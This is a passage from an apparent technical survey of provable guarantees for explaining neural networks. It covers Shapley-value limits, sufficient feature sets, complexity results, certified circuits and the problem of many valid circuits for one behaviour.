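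Some developers already account for rounding in their tools. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a certifier designed to do so. PyRAT's developers describe their tool, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, though not on GPUs. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, and they know of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies unpredictably.

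The other option is to change the deployed program. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, has a bounded rounding error, so it makes sound verification easier. Operators can also use software libraries that always compute in the same order, although *TAO* (2025) notes that these are considerably slower and require considerable engineering work. A company that runs its classifier on one fixed type of chip could reasonably accept those drawbacks. This approach seems harder for the developer of a downloadable model, since each user chooses the hardware.

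## Explaining one decision by its input features

A robustness certificate proves that small changes to an input won't alter a decision, but it doesn't identify which parts of the input the decision depends on. Someone refused a loan will want to know which facts about them counted. Researchers have two kinds of answer that come with a proof. A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its share in the output, and the best-known attribution, the Shapley value, is provably the only one that satisfies certain axioms. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values provably guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take.

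Suppose a bank's model has three yes-or-no features: a high salary, savings and a guarantor. It approves anyone who has a high salary, and anyone who has both savings and a guarantor. One applicant has all three.

### Why the Shapley value is unique

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply his rule to a model, one treats the features as players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary according to a chosen baseline distribution. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature joins the set, taken over all the orders in which the features could join. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies these four axioms:

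- the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features);
- two features that always make the same difference get the same value;
- a feature that never makes a difference gets zero;
- if one game is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

If all eight combinations of features are equally likely, the bank approves 5/8 of applicants. Fixing the salary raises this share by 3/8 if it is fixed first, by 1/4 if it is fixed second and by nothing if it is fixed last. The salary gets the average of these, 5/24. Savings and the guarantor get 2/24 each, and the three values add up to the required 3/8.

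The attribution is unique only for a given v, which depends on the baseline. If the baseline is instead a single applicant with none of the three features, the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The salary then counts four times as much as the savings, instead of two and a half times. Each attribution is unique for its own baseline, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either baseline.

A feature can also determine the output and still get a Shapley value of zero. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) constructed small classifiers whose Shapley values mislead about which features matter to a decision. A model with two binary features shows the problem. It returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns 4 if x2 = 0 and 0 if x2 = 1. For the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output of 1. But with a uniform baseline, fixing x1 before x2 lowers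 the average output from 1.5 to 1, while fixing it after x2 raises the average from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel, so x1 gets a value of zero and x2 gets −1/2.

Shapley values describe how the model's output came to differ from the average output, so a value of zero is not evidence that the model ignores a feature.

The reverse mistake is to take a non-zero value as evidence that a feature is related to the outcome. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Shapley values and several other popular attributions give weight to variables with no statistical association with the outcome. In the earlier probe example, neuron B carried only noise, which the probe used to cancel the same noise in neuron A. Giving B some credit correctly describes how the probe works, but it wrongly suggests that B itself carries information about French.

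### Attributions that do no better than guessing

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than guesses.

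Their main theorem covers every attribution that is complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the same number it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, the standard version of Shapley values for machine learning, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

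Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The user sees only the attribution and may apply any rule to it, even a random one. Let a be the lowest probability of a correct answer across all models whose output rises, and b the lowest across all models whose output falls. The theorem is that a + b ≤ 1, and a coin toss achieves a + b = 1.

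The theorem needs two conditions. The baseline must give some probability to values more than δ away from the current one, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine either kind of local behaviour with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

An example with a single feature t shows why the theorem holds. Suppose its present value is 0, δ is 0.2, and the baseline is uniform from −1 to 1. Completeness makes the attribution equal to f(0) minus the average of f. The models f(t) = t, f(t) = −t and f(t) = 0 therefore all have an attribution of zero, although the first rises, the second falls and the third is constant. Subtracting 6.25 × (t − 0.2) from each model wherever t is above 0.2 lowers each average by exactly 1, so all three attributions become 1, although the models are unchanged between −0.2 and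 0.2. Replacing 6.25 with other numbers can produce any attribution, however the model behaves near 0.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They used attributions to predict whether the output was sensitive to a feature and which way to move the feature to raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods, such as the gradient (the model's slope at the input), sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

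The gradient gives the right answer for a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the feature. This works without a theory of attribution because the user has said exactly what they want to know.

Retraining a model can reverse the ranking of two strongly correlated features, even if the old and new models are nearly equal in quality, much as near-optimal decision trees can split on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that in this case no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to the model and stable.

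### Features that force the decision

A set S of features is sufficient for the decision on an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in a stated region that has the same values as x on S.

The sufficiency of a feature set S is a guarantee about the classifier's behaviour, unlike the uniqueness of Shapley values. A verifier can prove it the same way it proves robustness, but with the features in S held fixed. If the empty set is sufficient, the classifier is robust over the whole region.

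The set of all features is always sufficient but useless as an explanation, so researchers look for a smaller sufficient set. The usual method, deletion, starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time in some order. For each feature, it calls a verifier once to check whether the other remaining features still force the decision. If they do, the method drops the feature, and otherwise it keeps the feature. The table shows two runs for the loan applicant, where the region contains all eight combinations of feature values.

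| Order | First call | Second call | Third call | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salary, savings, guarantor | drop salary | keep savings | keep guarantor | savings and guarantor |
| guarantor, savings, salary | drop guarantor | drop savings | keep salary | salary |

In the first run, the bank approves anyone with savings and a guarantor, so the explanation can omit the salary. The bank refuses people who have only one of the two, so the explanation must keep both. Of the six possible orders, the two that start with the salary give this answer, and the other four give the salary alone.

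Both explanations are subset-minimal, which means that removing any feature would break the guarantee. Deletion always produces a subset-minimal explanation if the verifier's answers are exact, because adding features to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient. A feature that was necessary at one step is therefore still necessary after later deletions.

However, only the salary is the smallest explanation. Blanc and colleagues point out that a classifier with d features can have two subset-minimal sufficient sets, one with a single feature and the other with d − 1. If a list of 783 requirements replaced "savings and a guarantor", for example, an unlucky order would return all 783 as a provably minimal explanation, even though the salary would have been enough.

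A proof that an explanation is the smallest would be an optimality certificate, where the explanation class is the sufficient sets and the objective is the number of features. One way to get a lower bound is to use contrastive reasons, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines as sets of features whose modification changes the prediction. A sufficient set must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason, because otherwise changing features outside the set could change the decision. If a verifier finds ten contrastive reasons, no two of which share a feature, every explanation must have at least ten features. The loan applicant would be refused after losing both the salary and the savings, so any explanation needs at least one feature, which proves that the salary alone is a smallest explanation.

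### Sizes and run times on images

For images, the features are usually pixels, and the region contains every image in which no pixel value changes by more than ε. Deletion then needs hundreds of verifier calls. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up these calls by merging neurons that behave alike, which produces a smaller network whose range of possible outputs always contains the original network's output. Any set of pixels that forces the label in the smaller network also forces it in the original. If the smaller network has a counterexample, the method tests it on the original. If the counterexample doesn't change the original network's label, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

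The table compares this with deletion on the full network. The sizes are averages at the time limit, which was 100 seconds for handwritten digits (MNIST), 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last two columns give the average time for a complete run.

| Images | Pixels | ε | Size, full network | Size, merged neurons | Seconds, full network | Seconds, merged neurons |
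|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.01 | 409 | 204 | 208 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 449 | 308 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 0.01 | 502 | 231 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

These networks are small. The digit network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the traffic-sign network has two convolutional layers and is 84.8% accurate. Even so, the faster method took nearly three hours to produce a complete explanation of one traffic sign. A run that stops early still returns a sufficient set, but the set may contain pixels that a longer run would have dropped.

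Heuristic methods are often far quicker. Anchors, which tests a candidate set on random samples instead of proving it sufficient, took about a second or less per image. But its sets were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. On traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in Bassan and colleagues' explanations lay on the annotated sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. So the proofs seem to have some value for people looking at the explanation, as well as for those who need a guarantee.

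The order of deletion matters in practice too. On the digits, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the pixels were ordered by how sensitive the output was to them, 176 when they were ordered by Shapley value, and 231 when they were left in the image's stored order. The choice of ε matters even more: the average was 59 pixels at ε = 0.007 and 219 at ε = 0.012. A user who sees 59 highlighted pixels needs to know ε, because the explanation could have contained several times as many pixels at a slightly larger ε.

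*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing an order in advance by dropping many pixels at once. Pixels that can each be dropped alone may not be safe to drop together, just as the loan applicant could lose either the salary or the savings and still get the loan, but not both. FAME therefore uses CROWN's linear bounds to calculate the most each pixel could reduce the margin between the predicted class and each rival. It drops pixels as long as the sum of these maximum reductions fits within the margin for every rival class, then tightens the bounds and repeats. VERIX+, an earlier method with an exact verifier, can then remove any pixels that are still unnecessary.

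| Network | VERIX+: pixels | Seconds | FAME: pixels | Seconds | Both: pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138.1 |

The experiments used an ε of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The networks were tiny, and the fully connected ones had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. On the last network, FAME's sets were smaller on average than those VERIX+ had proved minimal, even before FAME had any exact proof of minimality. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's sets were larger, and the final exact step hardly reduced them. A certificate of subset-minimality is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is short.

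On a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME finished, and its main search took about 32 minutes per image, but it could drop only 241 of the 1,024 pixels on average. The other 783 pixels are a valid explanation, but one that is unlikely to help much in understanding the decision.

### How hard exact answers are

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard several such questions are to answer for models with yes-or-no features. In the table, "polynomial" means that there is a method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

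| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Could changing at most k features alter the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

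For a neural network, a single counterexample proves that a set of features is not sufficient, but there may be no short proof that it is. Checking sufficiency is therefore a problem in coNP. Finding a small sufficient set requires searching through the candidates and ruling out every counterexample to the one chosen, which places the problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Even with an instant solver for NP problems, Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would have no efficient algorithm, unless two complexity classes that nearly all experts believe to be different are the same.

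The smallest explanation is easy to find for a linear classifier because one can sort the features by how strongly each supports the decision and test the top k. More surprisingly, finding it is NP-hard for decision trees, although deletion finds a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time. Even if a court used a fully readable tree, it could be hard to give a defendant the shortest correct reason for one prediction.

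These are all worst-case results, so they don't rule out fast answers for particular networks. They also differ in what they assume. NP-hardness means that no polynomial method exists unless P = NP. Some stronger lower bounds for other problems rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that takes less than exponential time and also counts the solutions.

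Lower bounds on the time needed to find explanations can therefore no longer rely on the hypothesis. The results in the table never relied on it and still stand, because a problem that can be solved in less than exponential time may still need far more than polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues also show that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones, but this depends on a different conjecture, which the refutation does not settle. The refutation also does not make explanations any faster to compute. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that would fit in a computer.

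### One input, and many that could never occur

An abductive explanation for a picture of a 7 covers that picture and nearly identical ones. With ε = 0.01, it doesn't apply to a picture of another 7, or to the same picture with a pixel erased.

An explanation is more useful when it holds over a larger region. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) let each free feature take any value in its full range, so the explanation becomes a rule. In their example, the network predicts flu for every patient with sneezing and a headache, whatever their age and weight. Such a rule is harder to prove, but Gomes and colleagues cut the time by up to 89% by trying quick interval bounds before each call to an exact solver.

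The full range also includes patients who could not exist, such as a one-year-old who weighs 150 kilograms. Such inputs can make explanations longer than necessary. Suppose the bank accepts guarantors only for customers with savings. Having a guarantor is then enough to ensure approval for every possible applicant. Deletion may still return "savings and a guarantor", because the model would reject an impossible applicant who had a guarantor but no savings. Shapley values have the same problem, since their averages can include impossible applicants.

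One can instead restrict the region to realistic inputs. When the restriction is a known rule, as it is here, one can add it to the verifier's constraints. The guarantee then depends on the rule, so it fails if a clerk mistakenly accepts a guarantor for a customer without savings. The restriction can also hide which features the model uses. Suppose another bank's model uses only savings, and its customers have savings exactly when they have a guarantor. Over realistic inputs, having a guarantor is sufficient for approval, even though the model ignores it. The unrestricted version is therefore better for an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, and for anyone worried about attackers, who can choose unrealistic inputs.

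A second reply is to allow rare exceptions, as Blanc and colleagues do. Their algorithm relies on a decision tree that approximates the model but may be far too large to build. To explain one input, the algorithm works out only the path that input would follow, one question at a time. The explanations are short for most inputs if the model's decisions typically depend on few features. But the main guarantee assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Nearly all possible images of 784 black or white pixels look like static, so a 99% guarantee could fail on every recognisable digit.

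A realistic distribution would solve this problem, but few recorded images match the fixed pixels exactly, so we would have to trust a generative model to fill in the other pixels.

Probabilities also make deletion unreliable. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the bank approves 62.5% of them, but it approves 50% of those without savings. For an applicant who has a high salary but no savings, holding the lack of savings fixed therefore makes approval less likely than fixing nothing. Since adding a feature can weaken an explanation, a feature that deletion kept at one step may become unnecessary after others are removed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a proof that finding a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which ordinary deletion is fast.

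## Circuits with proofs of agreement, minimality and stability

A sufficient set of pixels forces a network's decision, but doesn't show how the network reaches it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer neural networks, and they look for circuits to explain how a network produces its output. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are neurons, image filters or attention heads, with an edge wherever one node takes another's output as input. A circuit is a small part of this graph that produces a particular behaviour on its own. In one much-studied example of such a behaviour, GPT-2 small completes "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to" with "Jessica".

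### What replaces the rest of the network

The nodes in a circuit take inputs from parts outside it, so anyone testing the circuit on its own has to fill in those inputs, a step known as patching. The usual choices are zero, each removed part's average activation, or its activation on some other input.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes patching from another input as three runs of the model. One run uses the original sentence, and another an altered sentence that lacks the relevant information, for example because the names are different. The last run repeats one of these with a single component's activation taken from the other. The component is necessary if its activation from the altered sentence spoils the right answer, and sufficient if its activation from the original sentence restores that answer. A program called ACDC automates the search for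 circuits by repeatedly removing the edges whose patching changes the output least.

The patch value can determine whether a component seems to matter. Suppose a network's output is A + B, and B is 5 for every input. Replacing B with zero shifts every output by 5, which makes B look essential, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, which makes it look irrelevant. An ordinary test also covers only the inputs and patch values that somebody tried.

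### Agreement over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace these tests with proofs. Let f(x) be the full network's output, and let f_C(x; a) be the output of circuit C when the removed parts are fixed at activations a. They prove two kinds of agreement, each within a tolerance δ:

- over inputs: |f_C(z; a) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z, with a fixed;
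- over patches: |f_C(x; a) − f(x)| ≤ δ for a given input x and every a that the removed parts can take on inputs in Z.

A verifier takes only one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues build a larger network that contains both the full model and a copy of the circuit. For agreement over inputs, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For agreement over patches, the full model receives its own input z while the circuit receives x, and extra connections carry the full model's activations for the removed parts into the circuit. A version with three branches lets the verifier prove both kinds of agreement at once.

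To find a circuit, they apply the deletion method already used for input features to the parts of the network, working from the last layer to the first. They remove a part only if α,β-CROWN proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on the sample images. The table gives the results for agreement over inputs, with removed parts set to zero. "Held" is the share of tested circuits that agreed with the network over the whole region.

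| Data | Parts in network | ε | Tested: parts | Seconds | Held | Proved: parts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 0.23 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 0.31 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 0.11 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

The proved circuits hold in every case by construction, so the more informative result is that most of the tested circuits fail on some input very close to the images on which they passed. The proofs took three to fifty minutes per circuit on tiny networks. The MNIST network has hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons, and the TaxiNet network, which steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, has eight filters.

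Each circuit also covers very little. Hadad and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for every batch of three images from one class (or, for TaxiNet, three runway images), so a proved circuit for three birds does not explain how the network recognises birds in general. Larger regions require much larger circuits. At ε = 0.05 on MNIST, none of the tested circuits held, and the proved ones kept 29 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, circuits at just ε = 0.01 kept an average of 7.9 of 8 filters, nearly the whole network.

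For the image classifiers, the tolerance δ lets the correct class's score change by up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 5 on traffic signs. The other classes' scores are unrestricted, so a proved circuit can still give an image a different label. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the predicted class to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the tested MNIST circuits met the requirement. Those circuits averaged 5 neurons, compared with 12 for the proved ones, so the similar sizes in the table depend partly on how agreement is measured.

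Circuits found with zero or average patches satisfied agreement over patches in 33% to 63% of the cases that the verifier could settle. On CIFAR-10, the verifier timed out on 31% of cases. The proofs here are weaker than they may sound, because the patches come from images almost identical to the one the circuit is processing, so the removed parts still carry most of the information about that image. This probably explains why, on MNIST with ε = 0.005, the proved circuits had only 11 neurons while the circuits found with zero patches had 20. With patches from a region ten times as wide, the proved circuits had 23. In one run that required both kinds of agreement, even the empty circuit passed, because every activation came from a near-copy of the same image.

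### Four grades of minimality

Researchers generally prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a network of six nodes and two binary inputs:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the network returns x2. Removing a node means setting it to 0, and a circuit is faithful if it returns x2 on every input.

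| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its parts breaks it | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer parts | {v1} |

Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal. If v1 is removed, the other four cancel and the circuit always returns 0. Removing any one of those four instead leaves its partner uncancelled. The whole network is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, since removing v6 has no effect.

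Of the 64 possible subsets of nodes, 16 are faithful and five are subset-minimal: {v1}, and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. We can say that v1 produces the output and the other nodes cancel out, or that v1, v3 and v5 cancel out and v2 and v4 compute x2. Both descriptions are correct for every input. The proof that {v1} is the smallest faithful circuit shows that the first description is shorter, but all six nodes run in the intact network, and the proof does not show that v1 is the one that actually produces the output.

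### When a proof of minimality is valid

The grades also differ in how many checks they need. With 72 filters, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven checks, while a single deletion pass takes 72. Repeating the pass until no more filters can be removed guarantees local minimality, but could take more than 2,600 checks.

Even repeated deletion can end far from the smallest circuit. In the XOR network, it removes v6 and then stops with five nodes, whatever the order, because removing any other single node makes the circuit unfaithful. This happens because the test of faithfulness is not monotonic. A test is monotonic if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, but in the XOR network {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} is not. Monotonicity also made deletion work for input features, and Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, a single pass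 of deletion returns a subset-minimal circuit.

A monotonic test also makes it possible to prove a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal from the full network breaks the agreement. If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, just as every sufficient set of features contains at least one feature from each contrastive reason.

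Suppose a verifier has found the blocking sets {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}. The smallest set that contains a member of each, called a minimum hitting set, is {a, c}, so no faithful circuit has fewer than two parts. If the verifier then proves that {a, c} is faithful, the gap is zero and {a, c} is certified as a smallest circuit. If it isn't faithful, two is still a valid lower bound, and the search continues with larger blocking sets.

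This kind of optimality certificate takes a lot of computation. The MNIST network's 34 neurons form 6,579 sets of up to three, and each set may need its own call to the verifier. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, some circuits found by deletion matched the lower bound.

Without monotonicity, the bound can be false. Removing any one of the nodes v1 to v5 breaks the XOR network, so the method would find five single-node blocking sets and give a lower bound of five nodes for faithful circuits, even though {v1} is a faithful circuit with one node.

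Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it requires both kinds of agreement, the patch region contains the input region, and the activations are "closed under concatenation". The last condition means that if some parts take their activations from one input and the rest from another, some single input must produce the whole combination. This is a strong condition for a network with layers. If neuron B is computed from neuron A, usually no single image produces both A's activation on one image and B's activation on another. No circuit in the experiments was smaller than its supposed lower bound, which is encouraging, but anyone who relies on such a bound should first check that the closure condition holds for their network.

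### A circuit that survives changes to the data

The circuit that an algorithm finds depends on the examples it is given. A typical method for image classifiers scores each channel (the output of one filter) on 50 photographs of, say, crocodiles and keeps the highest-scoring share. With other crocodile photographs, it may keep different channels. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adapts randomized smoothing to this problem. Its certificate concerns the stability of the search, not the circuit's agreement with the model.

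Their method deletes each photograph with probability p, runs the circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A channel enters the certified circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, up to a small statistical margin. It is certified as outside the circuit if the algorithm rejects it that often. In all other cases the method abstains and leaves the channel out. The theorem is that certified decisions stay the same for every data set that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

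r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives ln 0.55 / ln 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1. Changing one photograph has no effect on the 60% of runs that delete it, so it can affect at most 40% of runs. A channel selected in 95% of runs therefore stays selected in at least 55%, which is still a majority. With two changed photographs, only 36% of runs delete both, so the share could fall to 31%.

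The proof uses this same argument, which establishes less than the theorem states. It shows that a certified channel is still selected in a majority of runs, but the channel needs 95% of runs to stay in the certified circuit. Suppose the algorithm selects a channel in 96% of runs, and somebody adds a photograph that makes the algorithm reject the channel whenever the photograph is present. The share falls to 0.6 × 96%, or 57.6%. Most runs still select the channel, but the method would now abstain and drop it, so a single edit changes the certified circuit.

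The certificate takes little time to compute. Anani and colleagues certified a circuit in ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 candidate channels, in 2.4 seconds by storing and reusing each photograph's scores. A single ordinary search took 1 second. Larger radii require more data because p has to rise. With 50 photographs per class, radii of 11 and above made the circuits noticeably worse, but with 1,000 photographs even r = 59 worked well.

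The table compares certified circuits with ordinary ones from the same algorithms. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when everything outside the circuit is switched off, and size is the share of channels or edges kept. Each circuit is shown at the size where it was most accurate.

| Model and test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Ordinary size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
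| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, blurred images | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ResNet-101, unusual settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ResNet-101, images chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, who received the drink | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, the same with long distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
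| GPT-2 small, a year later than a given one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points. The GPT-2 circuits have certified radii from 8 to 59. The largest radius came from a deletion rate of 99%, so each run kept an average of one prompt in 100. The prompts for each task follow a fixed pattern, which may be why the runs still agreed.

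### Stable and wrong

If an algorithm ignored its data and always returned the same ten channels, every run would select those ten and reject the rest. They would then be certified at any radius the user chose, even if they had nothing to do with crocodiles. A more realistic failure would occur if every crocodile photograph also showed water. A channel that detects water would score highly in nearly every run and be certified as part of the crocodile circuit.

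Abstaining seems to remove some irrelevant channels in practice. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified version dropped channels that responded mostly to hands and wrists and kept channels that responded to watch faces and dials. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on a different kind of image, the certified circuits usually changed less than ordinary ones. These findings are useful, but they are measurements and don't follow from the theorem.

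The accuracies on unusual images suggest that the certified circuits contain something about each class that carries over to new conditions, but they are harder to interpret because the test for each class uses only images of that class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Switching off the channels that favour other classes could raise the score in the same way. The ImageNet result is weaker still because the team tested the circuits on the same photographs they had used to find them.

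The certified circuits are least faithful to the full model on the images chosen to fool classifiers, where their accuracy is most impressive. The model classifies 7% of these images correctly and the circuits 94%, so they must disagree on at least 87%. A circuit that gets most of these images right explains little about why ResNet-101 misclassifies them. Such a circuit would fail Hadad and colleagues' definition, but their proofs don't yet cover networks of this size.

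### Many circuits for one behaviour

Neither certificate guarantees that the circuit is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria for a good circuit single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, 85 different circuits reproduced the output perfectly. The team then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

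As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the team counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not help much. In this approach, the researcher proposes an algorithm, changes one of its intermediate values, makes the corresponding change in the network and checks whether both give the same output. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly in the XOR network, at a combined 159 places.

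These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit in another XOR network. Some label a neuron as an OR gate, while others label the same neuron as a copy of one of its inputs. The two gates differ only when the copied input is 0 and the other is 1, which never happens in this network. If labellings that assign the same 0 or 1 to every neuron on every input count as one, the 24 reduce to six, which are still incompatible explanations.

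Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks only toy networks have many valid circuits would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scales. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The evidence for language models is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in models from three families. It found alternative circuits more often for questions on which the model had low confidence, where they were common, than for other questions.

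Another reply, from Makou and colleagues, is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They used a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the token groups achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

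*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst has to make and reaches the opposite conclusion about its own circuits, that they are not interchangeable. The two results are compatible, because Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method fixed. Changing the method may well produce circuits that differ in more than appearance. One choice an analyst has to make is whether a test keeps only the edges in the circuit or every edge that leaves one of its nodes. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra edges raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

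Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough without being unique, if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This seems right for an engineer who wants to change one behaviour, since any circuit that allows the change will do. It doesn't help an auditor who wants to show that a model makes no use of a person's sex, because even if one valid circuit leaves out that information, another may contain it. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't settle the matter either. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation.

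A claim about parts that all valid circuits share is safer, for the same reason that a feature is more convincing if every near-optimal decision tree needs it. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. The blocking sets of Hadad and colleagues can prove that a node is shared. If the test of faithfulness is monotonic and removing a single node breaks the agreement, every faithful circuit contains that node. Some networks have no such node, such as the six-node XOR network, where {v1} and {v2, v4} are both faithful but share no node.

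## Certifying that a sparse autoencoder can stand in for the language model

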